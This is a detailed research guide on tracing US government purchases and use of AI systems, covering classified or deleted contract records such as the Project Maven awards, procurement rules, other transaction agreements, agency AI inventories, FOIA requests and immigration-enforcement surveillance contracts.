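The Hungarian and Latvian police forces listed as partners in the CORDIS entry were recipients of the grant, so the EU was paying them to take part in research. The entry is not evidence that either country had bought a lie detector. In 2019 a reporter for *The Intercept* tried the system at a crossing between Serbia and Hungary, and it wrongly judged four of her 16 answers to be false. This was a trial of a prototype, so to show deployment a researcher would need evidence from a border force, such as a contract for the finished system or instructions telling officers to use it on ordinary travellers.

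## Records that are classified, delayed, deleted or kept outside the main databases

In the iBorderCtrl case, the EU's research agency had to tell Breyer that it was withholding documents, but a US contract can be missing from the public databases with no sign that it exists. A search that finds nothing could mean that the agency bought nothing, signed a secret contract, or signed an ordinary one last month that has not yet been published.

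### Finding out why a record is missing

It is better to consider secrecy last when a record is missing, because the other explanations are easier to check.

| Possible reason | How to check | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The military signed the contract less than 90 days ago | Search again later | The record appears |
| The purchase was too small to report | Request payment card records | A receipt or card statement |
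| The description is vague, or the record hides the company's name | Search by office, date and amount | A record that fits a known purchase |
| The record is in another system | Search for grants and other transaction agreements | An agreement with the same company |
| The buyer is exempt from the procurement rules | Find out which agency paid and which rules it follows | The law that exempts it, or a statement from the agency |
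| The contract is classified | File a FOIA request | A refusal on grounds of classification |

The last row often leads nowhere, because an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has any relevant documents.

More small purchases can go unreported in military operations. The reporting threshold is usually $15,000, but it is $25,000 for military purchases in response to a contingency, according to DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4* (2026). Units working away from their contracting office can also combine many purchases in one monthly entry. An entry that covers several overseas suppliers lists a generic identifier instead of their individual ones. The contracting officer must keep a log of the separate purchases, with dates and amounts, which is worth requesting under FOIA.

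Agencies can use a generic identifier instead of the company's own on a single contract if naming the company could endanger the mission, the company or the people receiving the goods. A search for the company won't find such a record, but a search by office and date might. The contracting officer must put a written decision to do so in the contract file, according to the *FAR Part 4 crosswalk*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's comparison of the old and rewritten rules.

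An agency may also get AI from another part of the government. Agencies don't report agreements with each other to FPDS unless one is buying something for the other. If a military laboratory built an image search tool and shared it with a border agency, there might be no record of a contract with the border agency.

### The secrecy rules

The main rule, section 4.606 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (*Reporting Data*), lists in paragraph (c) eleven kinds of transaction that agencies do not report to FPDS. Most are mundane, such as petty cash purchases and goods for resale in military shops. Item 5 covers purchases that another legal authority keeps out of the database, for instance because reporting them would compromise national security. Item 6 covers purchases for which the required data would be classified. Item 5 is broader because it could apply even when no single field in the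 record is secret.

Paragraph (d) covers agencies that don't have to follow the FAR. Poulson gives the CIA as an example. Other laws or policies may still require these agencies to report some information to FPDS, but they need approval from the office that runs it before they report to it. Their contracts could be missing from FPDS even if nothing about them is secret.

The military has a further exclusion for contracts and orders "that are themselves classified". A contract for secret work can therefore have a public record if the contract itself is unclassified. This is how Poulson found subawards for moving Maven equipment into a secret-level cloud.

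Military records that do become public appear 90 days after the signing date, "to minimize risk to military operations". The delay applies to each reported action, so a renewal is also hidden for 90 days. On 5 December 2026, the newest military awards in the public data should be from about 6 September. On 1 December 2025, GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) still lacked full data for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. A chart of recent AI purchases could therefore show a false drop in military buying.

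Company press releases and the Pentagon's own announcements can fill this gap sooner, at least while agencies still have to announce large awards.

The rewrite of the procurement rules has given these provisions new numbers.

| Rule | Old number | New number |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that another authority keeps out, such as for national security | FAR 4.606(c)(5) | FAR 4.301(a)(3)(v) |
| Purchases whose required data would be classified | FAR 4.606(c)(6) | FAR 4.301(a)(3)(vi) |
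| Agencies not subject to the FAR | FAR 4.606(d) | None |
| Military contracts that are themselves classified | PGI 204.606(2)(ii) | PGI 204.301-72(b)(2) |
| The military's 90-day delay | PGI 204.604(2) | PGI 204.301(b) |

*PGI 204.6*, part of the military's guidance on applying the rules (DFARS PGI), has the older version. The two FAR secrecy items are worded almost identically. Paragraph (d) has no counterpart, but this probably makes little difference because the FAR does not bind exempt agencies. The old section 4.603 also stated that all unclassified award data must be publicly accessible. The rewrite seems to omit that sentence, although the 2006 transparency act it was based on still applies.

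Both the old and new numbering are in use. Military contracting officers have followed the new text since 17 February 2026, but the official code still had the old numbering on 13 March (Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Part 4*, 2026). The new Part 4 is in the first package of proposed permanent rules, which the Federal Register (2026) lists as FAR Case 2026-001. The FAR Council published that package on 23 June and a second on 18 September, according to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. The proposals go further than the interim text, according to the same guide, so the final wording could change again.

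### The deleted Maven records

Around 2024, Poulson reported that the records of two ECS Federal contracts he had written about in 2021 had disappeared from the public databases. One was Pavement, a $142 million Project Maven contract for drone and satellite surveillance. The other, worth $52.25 million, involved combining open-source and commercially available data on an Army network called SUNet.

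He asked the Office of the Secretary of Defense about the deletions. Ten days later, an official cited FAR 4.606(c) and (d). The office refused to say whether the national security items in paragraph (c) applied, or which exempt agency had made paragraph (d) apply.

National security is still the most likely reason, because the other nine items in paragraph (c) are a poor fit for a large surveillance contract. Paragraph (d) is harder to explain, because both contract numbers begin with the code of an Army contracting office, and the Army follows the FAR. Perhaps an exempt agency was paying for the work or using the results. Poulson pointed out that the CIA's chief technology officer had previously held the same job at the Pentagon's AI centre, which once led Maven, but one person's career is very weak evidence of who was behind the contracts.

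Both paragraphs deal with what agencies initially report. Neither mentions removing records, and these had been public for about three years. The military's current rules describe FPDS data as "stored indefinitely", so they allow contracting officers to note in the contract file when they filed the FPDS report instead of keeping a copy. If someone later deletes the report, the file may not have a copy either.

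The contracts should survive longer, because agencies have to keep them for six years after the final payment. Anyone requesting them can quote the numbers W911QX20C0019, for Pavement, and W911QX19F0086, for the SUNet work. The F in the second number means it is an order under a larger agreement, which may have other relevant documents.

Tech Inquiry had saved both records before they vanished, and Poulson directed readers to its copies. The Pentagon's inspector general had also named Pavement in a report on Maven contracts, so there is official evidence for it. Without these sources, someone searching today would have no reason to think the contract had existed. A total of ECS's military work calculated from a new download could also be as much as $194 million too low.

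The best way to catch a deletion is to download an agency's records at least every six months, while SAM.gov can still return deleted ones, and compare the contract numbers with those in the previous file. A number can also disappear because the agency renumbered the contract or removed a duplicate or a mistake. Agencies can renumber a contract when it moves to another department, or when keeping the old number would be too much trouble, for example after a software change. The modification that makes the change must list both numbers. Before reporting a deletion, a researcher should look for the same company, dates and amount under a different number.

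Researchers can't use archives to recover contracts that were secret from the start, because no public copy ever existed. An empty search is therefore stronger evidence against a purchase when that kind of purchase usually leaves a record. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an agency bought a certain system. If 90 percent of such purchases leave a record that the search would find, as might be true of large direct purchases by civilian agencies, an empty result lowers the chance to about 9 percent. If only 30 percent do, as might be true of purchases for military intelligence, the chance is still about 41 percent. Both rates are hypothetical, because nobody knows the real ones.

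### Other transaction agreements

Some very large military purchases, including those made through other transaction agreements (OTAs), are hard to find for reasons mostly unrelated to secrecy. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Pentagon committed over $18 billion through OTAs in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. More than $16 billion of the 2024 total was for prototypes and about $2 billion for production. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with leading AI companies were also OTAs.

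The main appeal of OTAs is that the Pentagon and a company can negotiate almost all the terms from scratch. Companies new to military work often dislike the standard rules on intellectual property, the long wait for a contract and the need for a special accounting system. To use an OTA for a prototype, the Pentagon must meet one of four conditions, such as including at least one "nontraditional" contractor or sharing the cost with industry. Large companies can qualify as nontraditional, as Microsoft does in GAO's list of the largest recipients. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often order production from the same company without another competition.

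In March 2025 the defence secretary made OTAs one of the default ways to buy software, and an executive order in April directed the Pentagon to prefer them more widely. GovWin found little immediate effect. OTA actions rose from 1,849 in the first three months of 2025 to 2,069 in the next three. GovWin reports this increase as 118, close to the previous year's 100, but the difference between the two counts is 220. Its spending figures for the military branches and agencies total about $3.8 billion in the first period and $4.0 billion in the second, so spending rose only slightly.

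The word "prototype" can also mislead anyone looking for deployed systems. The Space Development Agency planned to have more than 100 satellites in service by 2026, all bought through prototype agreements, with no separate production stage. The Army fielded its first vehicles from one air defence programme in 2021, after awarding prototype agreements in 2018 and 2019. An AI system bought under a prototype OTA could also be in regular use, so the type of agreement doesn't show whether the system has been deployed.

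Even the Pentagon has difficulty following a prototype into production. Ten of the 18 weapons programmes GAO examined had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production. FPDS can identify production OTAs but can't reliably identify standard contracts that grew out of a prototype, so the Pentagon asks officials to report these by hand. In its report for fiscal year 2023, GAO found 48 agreements listed as standard production contracts, but only seven of them were. Most of the others were OTAs.

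The Pentagon said it had accidentally left a field out of its data request. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to track these contracts systematically. Until it starts tracking them, the best option is to search for later contracts with the same company and compare the product names.

It can be hard to tell which company received the money. About half of the money for prototypes goes through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities that work on a particular kind of technology. An administrator runs each group and passes the money on. One administrator, Advanced Technology International, is the named recipient of $15.5 billion in OTA obligations from 2021 to 2024, but most of that went to other organisations. A consortium for information warfare, where one might expect to find AI, had 810 members.

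In June 2022, GSA added fields to FPDS to identify the consortium members doing the work. GAO checked 2,431 records from 2023 and 2024 and found that 84 percent identified them correctly. The other 395 listed the consortium's administrator. Many of these errors occur because FPDS copies the original recipient's details when officials add a project by modifying an existing agreement, and the officials can't enter the new recipient. They keep the members' names in their own files, so a FOIA request for a particular project has a reasonable chance of producing them.

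FPDS records, now on SAM.gov, are a better starting point for finding OTAs than USAspending. Poulson has noted that USAspending left out the Army's agreement with Microsoft for augmented reality headsets. That agreement had a ceiling of almost $22 billion, although the Army later scaled it back and had committed only about $1.4 billion by April 2025. But the government at one point hid OTA records in FPDS from anyone who had not signed in, as Poulson reported in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars*.

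Because agencies report OTAs inconsistently, GAO asked Congress in 2023 to add them to the awards that agencies must report to USAspending. In 2026 GAO told senators that the problem remained.

The Stop Secret Spending Act would make reporting compulsory. Senator Joni Ernst, one of its sponsors, said officials had been "playing hide and seek with tax dollars", according to The Denver Gazette's *Democrats join Republicans for bill targeting ‘hide and seek’ federal spending* (2025). Congressional Record's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025* shows that the House took up its version, H.R. 2069, in 2026. The Senate appears to have passed its version, S. 872, since the U.S. Senate's *To amend the Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006* is headed "An Act".

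It is less certain whether either version is now law. PolicyRisk's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*, a page on a site that tracks legislation, lists H.R. 2069 as having become law. But PolicyRisk also lists S. 872 as still in committee, so its labels may be unreliable. Congress.gov has the official record. The Senate's version would allow three years to create a central display of OTAs, so a new law might not fill the gap for some time. An empty USAspending search is not evidence that the military has no OTA with a company.

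The Senate's version would also require a yearly report on funding that USAspending does not show, including the reasons it is missing, such as classified work. Researchers could then estimate how much is missing, even if they couldn't see the individual contracts.

### The argument over combining records

The security argument for withholding unclassified records is that harmless facts can reveal a sensitive one when combined. One record might name a company that makes image recognition software, another the military unit that bought licences for it, and a third the base where the company's engineers work. From all three, an enemy could work out what the unit can do and where. The 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if combining them reveals a secret that the separate facts do not.

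Poulson did something similar when he compared two unrelated subawards to identify the cloud service used for Maven. A foreign intelligence service could do this on a much larger scale. A sudden run of orders might also point to an operation that is about to begin.

Supporters of disclosure reply that the law already separates classified awards from unclassified ones, and that the public is entitled to see the unclassified ones. Congress also needs the records to check where the money is going. GAO has found that OTAs can reduce accountability and transparency, and it couldn't determine from the military's data how often prototypes led to production. The fault in FPDS that hides consortium members doesn't protect anyone, because it depends on how officials structured the agreement, not on how sensitive the work is.

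Governments can also protect an operation without removing the whole record. A 90-day delay can hide the timing of a purchase, and a generic identifier can hide the supplier. Neither helps much if the sensitive fact is that the military has a certain capability at all, so the argument for leaving the contract out from the start is stronger in that case.

The argument is much weaker for Pavement. By the time the record disappeared, Poulson had published the details and the inspector general had named the contract. ECS now advertises its work on Maven. Deleting the record may have made it harder to follow later changes to the contract, but the Pentagon did not give that as a reason. The deletion also drew attention to two contracts that few people had been watching.

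### What intelligence budgets can show

The US government publishes two totals for intelligence spending each year. The National Intelligence Program funds the CIA and national-level work at other agencies, while the Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence that supports military operations. For fiscal year 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported $76.5 billion for the national program and the Pentagon reported $29.8 billion for the military one, for a total of $106.3 billion.

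AI spending from the new money Congress provided for the two programmes that year can't have exceeded these totals, but that limit is too high to be much help. The totals also cover staff, satellites, buildings and everything else the agencies need, and the government doesn't publish a breakdown. AI could have accounted for 1 percent (about $1.1 billion) or 10 percent (about $10.6 billion), and the totals give no basis for choosing between them.

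Intelligence budget totals do not put an upper bound on total secret AI spending, because the military also has classified weapons programmes outside that budget. These could include an AI system for guiding a secret aircraft. The totals also do not put an upper bound on what the intelligence agencies commit in a single year, since some of the money remains available for several years after Congress provides it.

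Adding the intelligence totals to AI spending from public contract records could count some money twice, because the two overlap. For example, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gets money from the intelligence budget, but it published an award notice for Canyonlands, its AI contract with ECS.

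## Checking whether a purchased system is in use

A contract record can show that an agency bought an AI system, but proof that anyone uses it usually has to come from other documents. For US civilian agencies, the best place to start is the annual AI use case inventory. A use case is a particular job for AI, such as translating interviews, so one product can appear in several entries.

### What the inventories contain

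President Trump ordered agencies to compile inventories in December 2020, and Congress required them two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to post their 2025 inventories online as spreadsheets by 28 January 2026.

An entry should name the use, the office responsible and any vendor, and describe the problem the AI is meant to solve and what the system produces. It should also give the stage of development, the date the system started operating and a link to any public privacy assessment. Agencies answer further questions about testing, monitoring and appeals if a deployed use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The form has no field for a contract number, a price or the number of users.

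OMB classifies AI uses as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. It counts a use as operational if the agency is actively authorising or using it, so a "deployed" tool could be one that staff are allowed to use but don't.

Agencies can report 20 everyday uses, such as drafting documents or summarising reports, in a shorter list. DHS also gives licence counts for its ordinary office tools, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, and the Energy Department gives estimated counts on the DOE inventory page. These counts can show widespread access to chatbots that cost an agency almost nothing. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

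Agencies' combined list of AI uses for 2025 has 3,611 entries, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Fewer than half were fully deployed. Most were in pre-deployment or pilot stages, and about 9 percent had been retired.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory requirement, so readers can't check the Army's AI contract with ECS Federal against an inventory. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic research. They can also withhold an entry from the public for the same reasons they could withhold a document under FOIA, but not to avoid embarrassment.

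### How far to trust them

The inventories are a poor measure of growth. Government Executive reported a 105 percent increase from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop reported an increase of nearly 70 percent. FedScoop's figure implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The two totals probably differ because agencies added entries after the first count.

The number of AI uses an agency reports can depend heavily on the reporting rules. NASA was one of the two agencies with the most AI uses in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but it disclosed only 18 for 2024 and then 425 for 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase came from including more research projects, not from a major change in actual use.

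Auditors can compare an inventory with internal files and interview the people who run the systems. In 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that DHS did not verify whether its entries were correctly described as AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses the auditors checked was not AI.

A third audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publicly listed 49 AI uses in December 2024, but its internal inventory had 107. Most of this gap could be legitimate, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. But officials also told the auditors about several AI tools, bought under contract to help build criminal cases, that were missing from the internal inventory.

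Entries can also appear late. In November 2022, the IRS started work on a system to identify possible insider threats, but it did not add the system to the internal inventory until June 2025. Eleven uses took at least a year to appear. Failing to find a recent purchase in the inventory is therefore weak evidence that it is not in use.

Agencies also change old entries. DHS revised its 2025 inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the versions. ICE had changed the listed status of a licence plate tool from deployed back to pilot and removed its answers about safeguards. The status of a translation tool for immigration interviews went from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025. The tool had therefore been in use for about seven months when the January inventory listed it as pre-deployment.

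DHS also deleted the entry for an assistant that helped staff answer airline passengers' questions, and gave no explanation. Agencies are supposed to keep retired uses on the next annual list and can drop them after that. It helps to save every version of an inventory and compare entries by ID number, since names and descriptions change. However, OMB lets agencies remove the ID column from the public version.

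### Matching contracts to entries

Because inventory entries have no contract numbers, a researcher has to match them to contracts by company, agency, purpose and date. For example, Palantir has been an ICE contractor for years but first appeared in the DHS inventory in January 2026, with three new ICE uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One sorts tips from the public, another helps programmers write code, and the third, ELITE, is an app that helps officers find people's addresses.

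All three entries list the same company and agency, so only the purpose can show which one belongs to a particular contract. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, notes that *Wired* found a contract that appears to describe the tip-sorting system. If it does, the contract shows that the agency bought the software, and the inventory adds the agency's own account of how it uses it. The next step would be to check whether the contract's dates fit the system's start date. A later start date wouldn't rule out a match, because ICE could have added the work to an existing contract or tried the software first.

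Sometimes one agency holds the contract for a system and another uses it. ICE's inventory entry for Mobile Fortify, a phone app for identifying people by their faces or fingerprints, names the Japanese company NEC. But DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry explains that NEC is a vendor to CBP and that ICE has no direct contract with it. A search for ICE awards to NEC would find nothing relevant, even though ICE has listed the app as deployed since 20 May 2025. The relevant records would be CBP's purchases from NEC, including any through resellers.

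In January 2026 the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir, called "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp" in contract documents. The agency published its first inventory in March. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general later found that the inventory did not list the pilot, which looks for fraud in pandemic loans.

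The pilot could be missing from the March list because that list was for 2025. But agencies can update their inventories at any time, and in July SBA (2026) announced that it was deploying Palantir's software in a new phase of the project. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, but that doesn't explain the omission, because agencies have to list ordinary uses too. The contract and the press release are better evidence here than the inventory. They show that SBA bought the software and said it was deploying it, but not how many loans the software has flagged.

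### Privacy assessments, court papers and manuals

US agencies generally have to assess privacy risks before buying or building technology that handles personal information about the public. The resulting privacy impact assessment explains what data the system collects, who can see it and how long the agency keeps it. It is good evidence of what officials planned and what rules they set, but the final system may be different.

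For example, DHS's *Repository for Analytics in a Virtualized Environment (RAVEn)* describes an ICE data analysis platform that was still in development. To show that staff could use it, a researcher would need a later record, such as instructions for getting an account. An assessment may also name the agency's system rather than the supplier's product, so it helps to search for both.

Internal privacy documents can reveal more. 404 Media used FOIA to get one about Mobile Fortify. According to Michigan Public (2025), the document says that people cannot refuse to be photographed and that the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even without a match. These rules don't show how often officers scan people or whether officers follow the rules.

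Court papers can connect a system to particular people. The American Civil Liberties Union has sued over stops and arrests in Minnesota, and its case includes the use of facial recognition, according to Hendrix. The claims in a lawsuit are allegations, which the government may dispute. Sworn testimony from an officer who ran a search, or a search log filed as an exhibit, is much stronger evidence of use. But a single case can't show how common the practice is.

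User manuals are best for learning what a system can do. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* used leaked manuals to show that Mobile Fortify linked records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and states. A manual suggests that an agency has prepared staff to use the software, though it may describe features the agency never turned on.

### Requesting documents under FOIA

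A FOIA request should go to the office that bought or uses the system, and it should give the contract number, the product names and a range of dates. These are the most useful documents to request:

| Document | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Statement of work | What the supplier had to provide, often with the product's name |
| Licence counts and invoices | How many accounts the agency paid for, and when |
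| Renewal papers and justifications | Why officials wanted to keep the system, sometimes with details of its use |
| Usage reports or search logs | How often people used it |
| Training material and internal policies | Who could use it and under what rules |

American Oversight (2021) is a good model for a records request. The group asked ICE for its contracts with the data company LexisNexis, the related solicitations and any modifications. It also asked for documents specifying which LexisNexis tools ICE could use. Those documents are important because a contract may mention only a database subscription.

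The best evidence that an agency is using a purchased system is a usage record. Documents released under FOIA showed that ICE had searched a LexisNexis database more than a million times in seven months, according to the headline of RSN's *The War on Immigrants*, a repost of an article by The Intercept (2022). The count shows that ICE used the database, but not how many searches led to an arrest.

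Agencies can withhold information for nine reasons. The ones that most often affect AI contracts are classified information (exemption 1), companies' confidential business information (4), internal deliberations (5), personal privacy (6 and 7(C)) and law enforcement techniques (7(E)). Even a heavily redacted document can be useful. ICE (2023) used exemption 7(E) to black out the required features of SocialNet, a tool for searching social media, but left visible the product's name and the requirement for continuous access to major social media sites.

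The law normally gives agencies 20 working days to respond, but they often take far longer. The file name of the SocialNet release suggests that the Electronic Privacy Information Center made its request in December 2021 and received this batch, the fifth, in February 2023. Agencies can release documents for large requests in monthly instalments, so it can help to ask for the statement of work first and the emails later.

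If an agency misses the deadline, the requester can sue without first appealing to the agency. A judge can set a schedule for releasing the documents and make the agency justify what it withholds. The tracking number on the SocialNet papers includes the letters ICE uses for litigation, so they seem to come from a lawsuit. That release runs past page 960, but it still has redactions. Suing usually works better against delay than against redactions, since judges tend to defer to agencies on police techniques and national security.

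Records of AI use may be harder to get. The Department of Housing and Urban Development withheld more than 100 documents about using AI to find rules and contracts to cancel, according to a *Wired* report summarised in Revolving Door Project's *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026). Its labels for them included "draft of AI prompt". FOIA has no exemption for AI prompts, so the department would have to fit them under an existing one, most likely the one for internal deliberations.

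Some prompts may no longer exist by the time anyone requests them. In August 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reported on new guidance about which AI material agencies must keep. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a chatbot's answer may become a federal record if, for example, an official relies on it for a decision. Even then, the agency may be able to destroy it once nobody needs it. Invoices and contract files usually last longer, so requesting them is safer than requesting chat histories.

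### Testing contract searches against a leaked list

In July 2026, 404 Media published an internal list of ICE's investigative tools in *Leaked Document Shows the Surveillance Tech at ICE’s Fingertips*. The list is 12 pages long, dates from May 2024 and covers 115 systems in 11 categories, according to Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*. It briefly describes each system and explains how staff can request access.

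ICE compiled the list for its own staff and not from contract data, so the list could be used to measure a contract search's recall, the share of ICE's purchased tools that the search finds. Nobody appears to have published a match between all 115 systems and their contracts, so the recall is unknown. The 115 systems also include government databases that ICE didn't buy, such as the FBI's crime records and consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, so even a perfect contract search would find fewer than 115.

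It is possible to check a few of the tools that had already received public attention.

| Tool on the list | What it does | What was public before the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Recognises faces | ICE's September 2025 contract |
| Accurint | Searches public records | LexisNexis contract papers and FOIA records |
| ICM | Manages investigations | A $95.9 million Palantir contract from 2022 and a 2016 privacy assessment |
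| SocialNet | Searches social media | A statement of work released under FOIA |
| Cobwebs | Collects and analyses online information | ICE's planned purchase from Penlink |
| RAVEn | Analyses data from investigations | A privacy assessment |

The information about the ICM contract comes from 404 Media's *Inside a Powerful Database ICE Uses to Identify and Deport People*. All six tools had left some public trace, and five of the traces involved an actual or planned purchase. Journalists and campaigners had already investigated these well-known tools, so five in six is not the rate at which contract searches find tools in general. Obscure tools are probably much harder to find.

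A simple name search can miss a purchase. Biometric Update links Cobwebs to Webloc, which searches phone location data, but 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* describes Webloc as a Penlink product, so someone searching only for "Cobwebs" could miss ICE's more recent purchase.

In a proper test, the researcher would first remove the government's own databases from the list, then search for each remaining product, its maker, any former names and likely resellers. Only contracts in force in May 2024 should count as matches, because a later contract can't explain why the tool was on the list. The 2025 Clearview contract would therefore not count, though an earlier one might.

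The list shows that ICE staff could request access, which is stronger evidence of use than a purchase but weaker than a search log. RAVEn's mapping component was available to every ICE employee, while Clearview licences were for specific circumstances. The list is too old to include Mobile Fortify, ELITE or ICE's later iris recognition contract. Contract records and the newer inventory are better sources for those.

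### Looking for AI in government writing

The methods so far mostly depend on an agency releasing records or someone leaking them. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) instead looked for machine-written text in documents that governments had already published. This method can be used on military publications, which the inventories don't cover.

Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources. The documents dated from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, and from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into sections and estimated what fraction of the text was written by AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan averaged the scores within each source, then gave every source in a country equal weight.

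Scores for 2021 were close to zero everywhere. By 2026 the average was 0.07 for China (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the United States (0.01 to 0.11). These intervals overlap so much that the study doesn't show that Chinese officials use AI more. The score would be 0.07 whether AI had written 7 percent of every document or all of 7 percent of them, so it doesn't show what share of officials used AI or what share of documents involved it.

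Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. In China, the internet regulator scored 0.13 and the science ministry 0.11. The highest American scores were 0.10 for *Military Review*, an Army journal, and 0.08 for news from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. White House science office releases and AI-related documents in the *Federal Register* showed no signal, so the American average comes almost entirely from the journal and the DARPA news. The 2026 sample had just 13 DARPA documents and five from the White House office.

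The detector may also be wrong. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that paraphrasing can cause such programs to misclassify text, and that few independent tests have measured Pangram's accuracy in Chinese. Differences between types of document could also distort the comparison between countries. Pangram's maker partly funded the study, which is another reason to repeat it with a different detector.

Even a correct result would be weak evidence about a particular contract. The method can't yet identify the model, and an Army officer who writes an essay with a personal chatbot account would raise the score without the Army having bought anything. It also can't detect uses that don't produce published text, such as face recognition or drone targeting. A sudden rise in one agency's score would still be a good reason to search its recent software purchases or send a FOIA request for its chatbot licences.

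## What the records show about US immigration and border enforcement

ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) buy software for searching personal data, recognising faces and watching the border. They also buy gravel, office furniture and detention centres, so the largest totals in the news are a poor guide to their spending on AI. Democracy Now!'s *Private Companies Reaped $22B in Contracts with ICE & CBP Last Year* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* put one year of the two agencies' contracts at $22 billion in January 2026. More than $6 billion of that went to a gravel company helping to build the border wall. ICE's contracts with Palantir were worth just over $81 million, or about 0.4 percent of the total.

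### What the trackers counted

Mijente, an immigrant rights organisation, took a narrower approach in *The Tech Behind ICE*, written with Just Futures Law and the Surveillance Resistance Lab. The report tracks ICE and CBP contracts with 11 surveillance technology companies from 2013 to 2026, according to Akram-Boshar (2026) in *New Report Highlights Growing Partnership Between Surveillance Tech and ICE*. Choosing companies in advance avoids the problem of vague contract descriptions, but it leaves out every other supplier. The yearly total was under $50 million in 2013, according to beSpacific's *Report sheds light on ICE's booming arsenal of hi-tech surveillance tools*. It doubled from 2024 to 2025, to just over $310 million, and reached $513 million in 2026.

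The groups released their findings in late June 2026, so the last figure covers less than half the calendar year, or less than nine months if they used the federal fiscal year, which starts in October. Doubling it would not give a reliable full-year estimate, because a few large orders can fall close together. According to the groups' own summary, No Tech for ICE's *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies*, CBP awarded Anduril $363.4 million for border towers in the first half of 2026. If the $513 million includes that money, Anduril accounts for 71 percent of it and the other ten companies received about $150 million.

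It is also unclear whether the totals are obligations. The summary lists Clearview's contract at its $9.2 million ceiling, though ICE had committed $3.75 million. In a statement published with Shah (2026), *Witness Testimony*, Tania Unzueta of Mijente told members of Congress that Palantir had "received" more than $1.8 billion in federal contracts since 2025. Her figure includes a $1 billion agreement with Homeland Security, but the contract record, DHS (2026), shows that this amount was the ceiling and that the department committed nothing when it signed.

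The $513 million can't include that ceiling, which weakly suggests that the yearly totals are obligations. But the groups may have left the agreement out because it carries neither ICE's agency code nor CBP's. Anyone citing the totals should recalculate them from USAspending.

In *Deportation Dollars*, published by the criminal justice news site The Appeal, Weill-Greenberg and Corey (2026) used USAspending to count everything ICE buys. They found $8.4 billion in awards to more than 1,100 companies since 20 January 2025. Their database lets readers search for contractors by state, county or ZIP code, and it includes local governments, such as a Texas city that hosted an ICE hiring fair. The database is useful for finding local suppliers, but the total is a poor measure of surveillance because it includes $52 million for office furniture and about $154 million for combat training, weapons and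 restraints. It is also unclear whether "awarded" means money committed or potential value.

Project Salt Box, a watchdog group founded by the former military intelligence analyst Michael Wriston, publishes monthly reports based on USAspending and SAM.gov. In *Follow the Money*, Knepp, Wriston and m. (2026) put ICE's spending for July 2026 at $2.5 billion, its highest monthly total of the year, with two detention centres accounting for $1.5 billion. The group counts modifications as well as new contracts, so its totals include renewals, but its chart leaves out subawards. CBP signed no new border wall contracts in July and put at least $95 million into surveillance and detection equipment. Knepp and colleagues call this a shift towards technology, but it would take several more months of data to show one.

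EFF sorted ICE's purchases by type of tool. Quintin (2026), in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, drew on the group's own list of technology companies that sell to Homeland Security. These are the main contracts in the review with a value attached:

| Tool | Supplier | Value given by EFF |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking and copying phones | Cellebrite | $11 million |
| Unlocking and copying phones | Magnet Forensics | $3 million |
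| Spyware that reads encrypted messages | Paragon | $2 million |
| Phone locations and social media | Penlink | $5 million |
| AI analysis of social media | Fivecast | $4.2 million |
| Licence plate data | A Thomson Reuters subsidiary | $6 million |
| Face recognition | Clearview AI | $10 million |
| Combining and searching ICE's data | Palantir | $30 million |

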